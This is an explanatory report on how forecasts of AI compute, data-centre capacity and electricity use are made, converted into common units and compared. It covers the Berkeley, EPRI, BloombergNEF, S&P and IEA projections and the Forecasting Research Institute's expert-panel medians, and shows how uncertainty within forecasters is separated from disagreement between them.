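# Combining expert forecasts of AI compute and data-centre capacity, and testing claims that forecasters agree

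## What is being forecast, who forecasts it, and what counts as a consensus?

Forecasts of AI infrastructure are estimates of how much computing hardware, data-centre capacity, electricity and money AI will use in future years, most often 2027, 2030 or 2035. AI laboratories, energy agencies, investment banks, electricity utilities, research groups and panels of experts publish them. Governments and companies that have to act on these forecasts usually want a single figure, or at least assurance that the forecasters agree. But there are different ways to combine several estimates into one figure, and agreement among ten forecasters is weak evidence if they all took their numbers from the same source.

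Data centres are buildings that house servers, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and backup power. Servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, according to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Cooling uses from about 7% in an efficient large site to over 30% in a less efficient company-run one.

Electricity planners depend heavily on the forecasts because they must commit money long before demand arrives. A data centre can be running within two to three years, but a large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. The same article describes how forecasters in the US Pacific Northwest around 1970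 assumed that two decades of 7% annual growth in demand would continue. A public utility in Washington State began five nuclear plants on that assumption and finished one. In 1983 it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion in bonds, and some households in the region still pay for reactors that never ran. Forecasts that are too low also do damage. In August 2020 a heat wave pushed Californian demand above planning targets, and grid operators ordered cuts that left nearly half a million people without power. In national policy, the Trump administration has cited estimates of AI demand to justify more coal production and to keep fossil-fuel plants open past their retirement dates, according to the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation.

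### Four quantities and their units

Capital expenditure (capex) here means the yearly spending of large cloud companies on chips, buildings and equipment. The biggest of these companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, are called hyperscalers. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the capex of the largest technology companies at more than $400 billion for 2025, with a further rise of 75% expected in 2026.

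AI compute is the processing capacity available for AI. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single small calculation. Training a recent leading language model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026). Forecasters measure hardware in operations per second, and commonly express this rate in units of one reference chip, Nvidia's H100. A chip with twice the H100's peak performance counts as two H100-equivalents. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the research group Epoch AI put all the AI chips sold so far at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic.

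Data-centre capacity is measured in gigawatts (GW) of power, and one site can have three different figures. The IT load is the power the computing equipment can draw. Whole-facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. The grid connection is the maximum power the operator requests from the utility, which includes a margin for safety and growth.

Electricity use is the energy that data centres consume in a year, in terawatt-hours (TWh). Drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh. Estimates of electricity use also depend on what is counted. For 2025, Our World in Data gives worldwide figures of about 485 TWh from the IEA, which excludes cryptocurrency mining, and about 788 TWh from the Energy Institute and S&P Global, which include it.

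### From money to electricity

A forecaster who has a figure for one of these quantities can convert it into the others. For example, an investment of $44 billion typically buys a gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), with $30 billion going to IT hardware and $14 billion to everything else.

| Step | Conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|
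| Money to servers | $44 billion per GW | 1 GW of server power |
| Servers to chips | divide by 1.53 | 0.65 GW of chips, roughly 1 million H100-equivalents |
| Servers to IT load | multiply by 1.14 | 1.14 GW |
| IT load to whole facility, at peak | multiply by 1.4 | 1.6 GW |
| IT load to yearly electricity use | multiply by 1.14, by 71% and by 8,760 hours | about 8 TWh |

The three power overheads come from Epoch AI, which derived them mainly from the specifications of one Nvidia system. The chip count is a rougher estimate. It is based on Epoch AI's finding that the 15 million H100-equivalents sold so far would draw a little over 10 GW before overheads, but a site full of new chips would get more computing from the same power. The last row uses Epoch AI's figures for average utilisation (71%) and power usage effectiveness (PUE, 1.14). PUE is the ratio of a building's total energy use to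 that of its IT equipment. It is lower as a yearly average than at the peak, so the table uses 1.14 for the average and 1.4 for the peak.

The conversions are easy to get wrong. For example, assuming that the facility draws its full 1.6 GW all year gives 14 TWh, which is almost 75% too high.

Estimating capacity from electricity use is just as sensitive to assumptions. In June 2026, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that US data centres would use 649 TWh of electricity in 2030, an average draw of 74 GW. They assumed that data centres use half of their grid connection capacity on average, which implies 148 GW of connections. Had they assumed 70%, the same electricity use would have required only 106 GW. Electricity use can also rise without an increase in capacity. In a variant where the servers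 that answer users' requests are busier, electricity use rises to 782 TWh, but the required connections stay at 148 GW because the equipment is the same.

### How forecasters arrive at their numbers

The Berkeley projection is an example of a bottom-up model, a forecast built from counts of chips and servers multiplied by the power each draws:

electricity use = PUE × sum over equipment types of (units installed × average power × 8,760 hours)

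Smith and colleagues take shipments of servers and AI chips from the market-research firm IDC, which projects that yearly AI chip shipments will grow from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. They calculate the number installed in any year by assuming that each AI chip runs for five years. Average power then depends on how heavily the servers are used, which they put at 80% of maximum for servers that train models and, in 2030, 20% for servers that run finished ones. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the shipments are themselves a forecast. Chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead, and the market analysts project everything beyond that.

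Utilities and grid operators work from a project pipeline, the list of data centres under construction, planned or awaiting a grid connection. Many listed projects never get built. Requests cost little to file, so developers file several for one project, sometimes with several utilities. When the utility AEP Ohio tightened its requirements in 2025, its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Texas grid operator ERCOT now discounts the load that utilities report to it, based on past delays and how much of the load expected earlier is now in operation, the World Resources Institute reports. Satellite images can also help check the pipeline. Epoch AI uses them to measure the chillers and cooling towers at large sites and infer how much power each building can take.

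A simpler method is to extend a trend. Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, notes that the power requirements of data centres have roughly doubled each year, and that US AI data centres could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend holds. Small differences in the growth rate compound. Over four years, doubling annually gives a 16-fold increase, while growing 2.5 times a year gives a 39-fold increase. The choice of starting year can shift the estimated rate by as much as the gap between those two rates, or more. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 put growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023.

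Financial analysts start from company accounts, spending plans and prices. For example, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports the brokerage Bernstein's breakdown of the cost of a gigawatt by supplier. Mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third of the total, and chip foundries for about $1.1 billion per gigawatt. An analyst can use such a breakdown to convert a forecast of gigawatts into a forecast of one supplier's sales, or to convert capex into gigawatts. Analysts can also assess whether companies can sustain this spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capex of five large companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

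The last method is expert judgement, which means asking informed people what they expect. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, runs panels of AI specialists and of people with strong forecasting records. Elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining experts' estimates and their uncertainty about them. The other methods also use judgement, though usually less formally. Smith and colleagues adjusted several assumptions after comments from industry, and IDC's analysts consult experts before settling their shipment figures.

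### Scenarios and probabilistic forecasts

Many of the best-known numbers in this field come from scenarios, which are projections of what follows from stated assumptions, with no probability attached. Researchers at the RAND Corporation introduced the term in the 1960s, and one of them, Herman Kahn, later explained that they chose it "to deglamorize the concept" (Pielke, *Hits and Misses*, 2025). The IEA distinguishes exploratory scenarios, which project where present policies lead, from normative ones, which map a path to a fixed goal. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) also warns readers not to regard any individual scenario in the agency's yearly outlook as a forecast.

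News coverage tends to leave out the warning. In November 2026 the IEA published a figure of 1,000 TWh for the world's data centres in 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* correctly attributes the figure to the Stated Policies Scenario, which is exploratory, but opens by saying it "is expected". Tom's Hardware's headline, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, doesn't mention a scenario at all. The IEA's own wording makes this mistake easier to make. Its earlier report on AI and energy called a similar figure its "central projection" and said that bottlenecks had made more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, without giving a probability for any of them.

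Ranges can be misread in the same way. Smith and colleagues give 521 to 843 TWh for the United States in 2030. They calculated the ends by setting all uncertain assumptions to their lowest values, then all to their highest, and they think it unlikely that all would be extreme together. The range is a stress test with no stated probability, such as 90%, of containing the outcome.

A probabilistic forecast states how likely different outcomes are, often using percentiles. Suppose a forecaster gives 450 TWh as the 10th percentile for US data-centre electricity use in 2030, 620 as the 50th and 900 as the 90th. She believes there is a 10% chance that the true figure will be below 450, a 50% chance that it will be below 620, and a 10% chance that it will be above 900, which leaves an 80% chance that it will fall between 450 and 900. Once the outcomes of many such forecasts are known, we can check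 how often they fell inside her 80% ranges. If they did about 80% of the time, she is well calibrated. A scenario can't be checked this way, because a miss may only mean that its assumptions did not come true.

### Three meanings of "consensus"

On Wall Street a consensus estimate is an average, usually the mean or median of the figures that analysts have published. An average always exists, whatever the analysts think of one another's work. Take three invented forecasters of US electricity use in 2030:

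| Forecaster | Best estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 400 TWh | 350–450 |
| Ben | 600 TWh | 550–650 |
| Chloe | 1,100 TWh | 950–1,250 |

Their mean is 700 TWh, which lies outside all three ranges, so each forecaster would consider it unlikely. A newspaper could still accurately report a consensus of 700 TWh if it used the word as Wall Street does, to mean the average of analysts' forecasts.

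Economists often use "consensus" instead to mean the degree of agreement among different people's point predictions of the same target, as Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) do in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*. By that definition, Ana, Ben and Chloe have almost no consensus, while three forecasters who predicted 680, 700 and 720 TWh would have a good deal, even though both groups have the same mean.

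A narrow spread does not prove that forecasters are confident. Each member of the second trio might privately hold an 80% range from 400 to 1,100 TWh. Zarnowitz and Lambros distinguish disagreement between forecasters from uncertainty, which is the width of each forecaster's own distribution. In survey data on US inflation and output, they found that the spread of point forecasts tended to understate uncertainty. Point forecasts can also suggest disagreement where there is none. If one forecaster reports her most likely value and another reports his mean, they can publish different numbers despite having identical beliefs. A narrow spread may also arise because the forecasters share a source. If three of them bought the same shipment data, for example, any error in it will affect all three forecasts.

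Consensus can also mean agreement reached by discussion, as when a committee issues a joint figure. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe meet, compare assumptions and publish 600 TWh. Ana may have raised her estimate from 400 because Ben showed her orders she had not known about. Or she may still believe 400 and have signed because the meeting had to end. The published number is the same either way, so readers can tell which happened only if each person's private estimates were recorded before and after the meeting.

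## How far apart are current forecasts once they measure the same thing?

Published forecasts of the power of US data centres in 2030 include 94, 118, 148 and 183 GW. The largest is almost twice the smallest, but the four figures measure different things. For example, the forecast that gives 94 GW predicts higher electricity use than the one that gives 148 GW.

The 148 GW figure is an estimate of grid connections by Smith and colleagues at Berkeley. The 94 GW figure comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry. *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, builds EPRI's three scenarios from lists of data centres operating, under construction or planned in each state. The low scenario assumes that most of the projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning will be running by 2030 (EPRI, 2026). The high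 scenario assumes that all the projects in both groups will be running, plus 30% of those in early planning.

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, also works from the project pipeline. Its *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW and includes a second scenario that starts from expected sales of AI chips. The 183 GW comes from *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026), which uses a forecast by 451 Research, a part of S&P Global that tracks the technology market. Another S&P Global publication, *The AI Revolution's Power Problem* (2026), puts US capacity at 152 GW. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* cites the IEA's April 2025 forecast that US data centres would use 425 TWh.

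| Forecaster | Date | Region | Quantity in 2030 | Method | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | US | Electricity use, without cryptocurrency mining | Bottom-up model | 649 TWh (521–843) |
| Blanford and colleagues | February 2026 | US | Electricity use, with cryptocurrency mining | Project pipeline | 380–790 TWh (9–17% of US electricity) |
| Blanford and colleagues | February 2026 | US | Nominal IT capacity | Project pipeline | 56–132 GW |
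| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US | Installed capacity | Project pipeline | 118 GW (160 GW in the chip-based case) |
| S&P Global | April 2026 | US | Grid power, with cooling and cryptocurrency mining | Market tracking | 183 GW |
| S&P Global | June 2026 | US | Data-centre capacity | Market tracking | 152 GW |
| IEA | April 2025 | US | Electricity use | Bottom-up model | 425 TWh |
| IEA | 2026 | World | Electricity use | Bottom-up model | 950 TWh |

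### What the gigawatts refer to

EPRI's 94 GW appears without a definition on a slide in Scott (2026), in *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, beside the high scenario's 17% of US electricity. The figure is almost certainly average draw. Drawing 94 GW all year uses 823 TWh, close to the high scenario's 790 TWh, and the slide's low figure of 45 GW gives 394 TWh, close to the low scenario's 380 TWh. The 94 GW can't be capacity, because EPRI's high scenario has 132 GW of IT capacity. It should therefore be compared with Berkeley's average draw of 74 GW, not its 148 GW of grid connections.

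BloombergNEF calls its 118 GW "installed" capacity, which could mean IT load or the whole facility. The difference matters a good deal:

| If 118 GW means | TWh per GW | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| IT capacity | 6.0, the ratio in EPRI's high scenario | about 710 TWh |
| Whole-facility power at peak | 5.1, from Epoch AI's overheads and utilisation | about 600 TWh |
| Grid connections | 4.4, with half of each connection in use | about 520 TWh |

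On any of these readings, the 118 GW forecast involves less electricity than the 94 GW one.

Two forecasts can also give the same number by coincidence. A slide in Teneo's *Data Center Flexibility* (2026) shows an older Berkeley forecast next to one from EPRI, both with a top value of 132 GW. The Berkeley figure is for 2028 and corresponds to 580 TWh if data centres use half of their capacity. EPRI's figure is for IT capacity in 2030 and corresponds to 790 TWh.

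S&P's 183 GW is harder to convert into TWh. It covers grid power for computing, cooling and lighting. According to Hering and Dlin (2025), an earlier edition of the forecast left out data centres that ordinary companies own for their own use. If data centres draw half of the 183 GW on average, they will use about 800 TWh a year. S&P's other forecasts suggest a higher average. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report*, which predates the 183 GW forecast, forecasts 728 TWh in 2030. S&P's two forecasts from 2025 put grid power in 2030 at 117 and 134 GW, so 728 TWh would mean an average draw of between 62% and 71%. At those rates, 183 GW would mean roughly 990 to 1,140 TWh a year.

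Percentages also depend on the total that each forecast divides by. Berkeley's highest case, from Smith and colleagues, is 843 TWh, or 15.3% of US electricity. EPRI's high scenario is lower, at 790 TWh, but is a larger share, at 17%. Smith and colleagues divide by a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, and their figures imply total US use of about 5,500 TWh in 2030. EPRI's figures imply about 4,650 TWh.

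### Different starting points

The forecasters also disagree about how much capacity already exists. BloombergNEF counted 47 GW at the end of 2025, according to the trade publication Utility Dive, while S&P counted 64 GW of grid power.

| Forecaster | 2025 | 2030 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | 47 GW | 118 GW | 2.5 times |
| S&P Global | 64 GW | 183 GW | 2.8 times |
| Smith and colleagues | 234 TWh | 649 TWh | 2.8 times |

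The growth rates are much closer than the totals. Applying BloombergNEF's growth rate to S&P's starting figure gives 162 GW for 2030. So about 44 GW of the 65 GW gap between the two forecasts comes from their different starting figures, and about 21 GW comes from their different growth rates over the next five years.

Different definitions explain some of the gap between the forecasts' starting points, but not necessarily all of it. For 2025, S&P put US data-centre electricity use at 366 TWh and Berkeley put it at 234 TWh. S&P includes cryptocurrency mining and Berkeley does not, which explains part of the gap. But S&P's capacity forecasts leave out company-owned centres, which Berkeley counts.

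The same pattern appears worldwide. The IEA expects data-centre electricity use to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, an increase of 465 TWh. 451 Research's *Power scarcity for US data centers requires creative thinking, off-grid solutions* (2025) forecasts an increase of 1,084 TWh, more than twice as much. But at its stated growth rate of 13% a year, an increase of that size implies that data centres already used about 1,290 TWh in 2025. Use would then grow to 1.8 times its 2025 level by 2030, slightly less than the 2.0 times the IEA expects.

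Some forecasts give only the increase. According to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), utilities expect US peak demand to grow by 166 GW in five years, with data centres responsible for about 55% of that growth, or about 91 GW. Utility Dive reports a Bank of America estimate of roughly 125 GW. The corresponding increases are 71 GW for BloombergNEF and 119 GW for S&P.

### How much each assumption moves the Berkeley forecast

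Once forecasts are in the same unit and start from the same place, what remains is mostly a set of assumptions about chips and how people use them. Smith and colleagues changed these a few at a time:

| Assumption | Reference case | Variant | Use in 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips installed in the US | Market forecast | 15% fewer | 578 TWh | −71 TWh |
| Custom AI chips | Market forecast | 15% more | 664 TWh | +15 TWh |
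| Average life of an AI chip | 5 years | 4 years | 590 TWh | −59 TWh |
| Utilisation of servers answering users, and idle power of AI servers | 20% and 20% | 30% and 30% | 782 TWh | +133 TWh |
| All at their lowest | | | 521 TWh | −128 TWh |
| All at their highest | | | 843 TWh | +194 TWh |

The last two rows also vary how busy the training servers are, and the highest case extends chip life to 5.5 years.

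The largest single change comes from how servers behave between requests. Berkeley's model calculates a server's average power as follows:

average power = (power when working × utilisation) + (power when idle × (1 − utilisation))

Suppose a server has a maximum rating of 10 kW and draws 8 kW when working. If it works 20% of the time and its idle power is 20% of the rating, it averages 3.2 kW, made up of 1.6 kW from working and 1.6 kW from idling. Raising both values to 30% gives 2.4 + 2.1 = 4.5 kW, an increase of about 40%. Across all AI servers in Berkeley's model the increase is smaller, about 28%, partly because training servers are already busy.

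Little data is available to show which values are right. The 20% figure for idle power comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware architect at a large chip company confirmed it. Other industry experts suggested idle power could reach 50% where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. The utilisation figure depends on expert opinion, and Berkeley's previous report assumed 40%.

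The effect of chip life on electricity use depends on whether operators replace failed chips. Smith and colleagues hold purchases fixed, so a shorter life leaves fewer chips running and electricity use falls. If operators bought replacements, electricity use would fall by less or not at all. Smith and colleagues cite reports of chips lasting only one to three years in some deployments, but also of servers running for more than five.

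Berkeley's total also includes chips in other countries. The market data it uses counts every custom AI chip in the world as being in the United States, although Google, for example, runs some of its own in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Since 15% more custom chips adds 15 TWh, all of them together account for about 100 TWh in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 ended up in the US. If that share also held for custom chips, about 28 TWh of Berkeley's total would be used in other countries.

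Global chip supply also limits how high US forecasts can plausibly be. According to Utility Dive, London Economics International calculated that meeting projections of US data-centre load in 2030 would take 90% of the world's chips, which it called unrealistic. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, commissioned the work, but the 90% figure is well above Epoch AI's 72%.

### How much of the disagreement is real

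Three of the 2026 forecasts give similar figures for electricity use. EPRI's middle scenario is 13% of US electricity, which is about 575 TWh if its total lies midway between those of the low and high scenarios. Berkeley forecasts 649 TWh, and BloombergNEF's range of 520 to 710 TWh includes both. EPRI and Berkeley differ by about 75 TWh, which is less than the effect of Berkeley's assumptions about utilisation and idle power. The agreement is looser than it looks, though, because BloombergNEF's figure could change by almost 200 TWh once its definition is known, and EPRI's would fall if it left out cryptocurrency mining.

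S&P's forecast is higher on any reasonable conversion. It exceeds Berkeley's by about 150 TWh if converted to 800 TWh, and by almost 500 TWh if converted to 1,140 TWh. Cryptocurrency mining accounts for some of the difference, but S&P also expects more growth than BloombergNEF does.

The IEA's US forecast of 425 TWh is 224 TWh below Berkeley's 649 TWh. Definitions can't explain the gap, since both forecasts exclude cryptocurrency mining and use bottom-up models. Smith and colleagues attribute it to assumptions about chip and server shipments, and the IEA's US figure is also more than a year older. The IEA's newer world total of 950 TWh is also hard to reconcile with Berkeley's US figure. Subtracting one from the other leaves 301 TWh for all other countries in 2030, compared with 251 TWh in 2025, so data-centre electricity use outside the US would grow by only 20% in five years.

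Forecasts also differ in how they treat limits on growth. Berkeley's model assumes that power will be available for the chips it counts, and it does not represent grid shortages. BloombergNEF's 118 GW forecast allows for those shortages. Its chip-based case, which is 42 GW higher in 2030, estimates how much power AI hardware would need if nothing else held construction back. BloombergNEF presents the chip-based case as an upper bound, so the 42 GW gap is its estimate of the capacity that bottlenecks prevent. The true shortfall would be larger, because the chip-based case counts only AI servers, while the 118 GW covers all data centres.

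Press coverage can also confuse total demand with added capacity. Utility Dive describes BloombergNEF's chip-based case as 207 GW of US demand by 2033, but that figure is the capacity added between 2023 and 2033.

### Forecasts of AI compute

Epoch AI's two growth estimates for AI compute in 2026 measure different things, so the lower second figure does not necessarily mean a sharp slowdown. In January, Epoch AI reported that total global AI computing capacity was growing 3.3 times a year, or doubling every seven months. Its October figure, mentioned earlier, covers only newly sold chips and was 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months. Total capacity can grow faster than sales for some time after a surge in sales like the one in 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Epoch AI does find signs that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically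 significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The number of AI chips and their total computing power grow at different rates. From the second to the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's custom chips by about 65%, to roughly 800,000. The computing power of those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster. The two rates are easy to confuse. A *New York Times* article from July 2026, quoted by chipbriefing (2026) in *Weekly*, put the world's stock at about 20 million AI chips and projected 200 million by the end of 2028, assuming a doubling every nine months. If that rate describes computing power, the number of chips will grow more slowly than the article projected.

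Even computing power can be measured in more than one way. Epoch AI found that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Running agents also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data, and newer chips have improved in both.

To get from compute to power, a forecaster divides the growth in compute by the improvement in energy efficiency. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint study with Epoch AI, took growth of 2.3 times a year in Nvidia's installed computing power and an efficiency gain of 1.4 times, which gives growth in power of about 1.64 times a year. For the largest single training run, the study also allowed for longer runs, which spread the same work over more time:

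growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (efficiency gain × growth in duration)

The study's central estimate is that the power needed for the largest training run grows 2.6 times a year, with compute growing 4.2 times, efficiency improving 1.33 to 1.52 times and runs lengthening by 10 to 20%. It projected that the largest run would need 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

For all AI data centres together, EPRI compared four ways of projecting peak power, including cooling:

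| Basis | Yearly growth | World, 2030 | US, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in installed Nvidia chips | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Rapid expansion of chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Capex growing at its 2025 rate | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Bloomberg Intelligence's capex forecast | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

In the last two rows, the growth rate applies to yearly spending, and capacity grows faster because each year's purchases add to existing capacity. The second row uses the same 70% growth rate as a 2025 RAND forecast, which put AI capacity at 10.7 GW at the start of that year.

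EPRI calls the results broadly similar, although the highest is more than twice the lowest. All four start from 10 GW worldwide in 2025 and assume that half of the capacity will be in the US, so their agreement on these two numbers is not evidence for either.

Later data suggest that both were too low. In January, Epoch AI gave a figure of 10 GW for all AI chips sold by then, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Adding overheads brings this to about 24 GW, assuming all the chips were running. At EPRI's growth rate of 64% a year, 24 GW at the start of 2026 would become about 175 GW four years later, compared with the 120 GW in the table. If 72% of that were in the United States, as Epoch AI's US share implies, the US total would be about 126 GW, more than twice the 60 GW that EPRI obtained with the same growth rate.

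Berkeley's forecast falls between the two. In it, AI servers account for 55% of data-centre electricity in 2030, or about 405 TWh with their cooling and power losses. That is an average draw of 46 GW, which would require about 93 GW of grid connections if data centres draw half their connected capacity on average.

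## What do surveys and forecasting panels of experts predict?

Much of the gap between published forecasts comes from differences in what they count. A survey can avoid this problem by asking many people the same question, with the same definition. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run roughly monthly since June 2025, does this for AI. Its median forecasts are that AI will use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and that the world's largest data centres will reach 92 GW of capacity by the end of that year. But panellists can read the published forecasts, and the survey gives them some, so it isn't clear how much their answers add to them.

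### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, or waves, of a forecasting panel. At least one wave was completed by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters (people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions.

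The institute sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It invited highly cited AI researchers, economists who publish on AI, contributors to leading models, think-tank staff and people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI. Respondents could also recommend others. None of these recruitment methods targeted power engineers, utility planners or data-centre builders, so questions about electricity are probably outside many panellists' fields.

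Of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists, 280 (about 7%) completed a survey. The share was 11% for policy specialists but only 3.5% for people in industry. Such a low rate matters if people with certain views are more willing to answer. Murphy and colleagues found that employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement about directing resources towards improving the world, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. The survey's definition of such ties was broad and included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

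Murphy and colleagues correct for this by raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts respondents' weights until the sample matches the invited group on each chosen characteristic. Answers from lab employees, for example, count about twice as much. The main results barely changed, which suggests these two imbalances did little harm. But raking works only if the lab employees who responded think like those who didn't. If the people who know most about their company's chip orders are the least free to take part, weighting can't replace their missing knowledge.

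### What panellists are asked and what they predict

Each wave has five or six questions. Experts receive about $167 per survey, and the institute also awards prizes for accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spends 90.

For most quantities, panellists give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. LEAP then takes the median of each percentile separately across the panel. The three numbers for the "median expert" may therefore come from three different panellists, and the range between the outer two is not a confidence interval for the panel as a whole.

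LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts on the share of US electricity that AI will use. They responded in August and September 2025:

| Year | Median 25th percentile | Median 50th percentile | Median 75th percentile | Middle half of experts' 50th percentiles | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 4% | 7% | 3–6.4% | 3% |
| 2030 | 4.5% | 7% | 12% | 5–10% | 6% |
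| 2040 | 6% | 12% | 20% | 8–19.7% | 10% |

No official figure exists for AI's current share, so the institute estimated a baseline of 1% for 2024. From that baseline, the median expert's forecasts imply that the share will grow by about 38% a year to reach 7% in 2030, then by only about 5.5% a year to reach 12% in 2040.

The 7% is close to what the latest Berkeley model implies. Berkeley expects all data centres to use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). AI servers account for 55% of that, or 6.5% of US electricity. Including their cooling and power losses brings the share to 7.4%.

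LEAP asked about capacity in Wave 4, in November and December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median forecasts for the world's hyperscale data centres at the end of 2030:

| Group | Median forecast | Multiple of the 2024 level (36 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 92 GW | 2.6 |
| Superforecasters | 86 GW | 2.4 |
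| Public | 83 GW | 2.3 |

The difference between experts and superforecasters is not statistically significant. The question uses the IEA's definition of a hyperscale data centre, a site with 100 MW of capacity. The institute's summary doesn't specify whether the gigawatts refer to IT load or to the whole facility.

The 92 GW looks low next to some forecasts for the United States alone, such as BloombergNEF's 118 GW, though BloombergNEF also counts smaller sites. It is also hard to reconcile with the panel's own forecast that AI will use 7% of US electricity, which is about 325 to 385 TWh depending on total US use. If the world's hyperscale sites use 4.4 to 6.0 TWh per gigawatt, the range used earlier for US forecasts, 92 GW corresponds to about 405 to 550 TWh. AI in the United States would then use the equivalent of 60% to 95% of that electricity, leaving little for AI in other countries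 or for ordinary computing. Both medians could still be right if many AI servers are in smaller sites. But panellists answered the two questions three months apart with different background material, and they may never have compared their answers.

More recent waves have covered robotics, the economic effects of AI, security and AI timelines. The published highlights of Wave 8, from April and May 2026, include no new forecast of capacity or electricity, so the 92 GW still reflects what panellists thought in late 2025. Their views may have changed since then. In Wave 8, LEAP repeated a 2025 question about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'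 from 7.50 to 7.89. Although the averages changed little, 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

### Uncertainty within forecasters and disagreement between them

A median doesn't tell us how sure the experts are or how much they disagree. Take three invented panels that forecast AI's share of US electricity in 2030. Each has three members and a median of 7%. The table gives each member's standard deviation, a measure of how wide that person's own distribution is, and the variances, which are standard deviations squared:

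| Panel | Members' central estimates | Standard deviation of each member | Variance within members | Variance between members | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and agreed | 7, 7, 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unsure but agreed | 7, 7, 7 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Divided | 3, 7, 11 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 16 |

The last column follows from the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the members' own variances + variance of the members' means

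In the divided panel, the members' means are 4 below the average, equal to it and 4 above it, so the variance between members is (16 + 0 + 16) ÷ 3 = 10.7.

The unsure panel and the divided panel have the same total variance, but a planner should treat them differently. Members of the unsure panel agree that nobody knows the answer, so asking them to discuss their forecasts will not help much. In the divided panel, at least two members have central estimates that are far from the true value, and asking members for their reasons may show who has better information.

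LEAP's experts are about halfway between these two cases. Across all questions with percentiles, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. For electricity in 2040, the shares are 54% within and 46% between. They calculate the split by fitting a smooth curve to each expert's three percentiles and taking a weighted average of the curves, which is called a linear pool. Half of the pooled distribution for 2040 lies between 6.3% and 24.1%, so it is a much less definite forecast than the single figure of 12%.

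The split is approximate. Variance depends heavily on extreme outcomes, but panellists give no percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th. The fitted curves fill in these tails, so a different type of curve could produce a different split.

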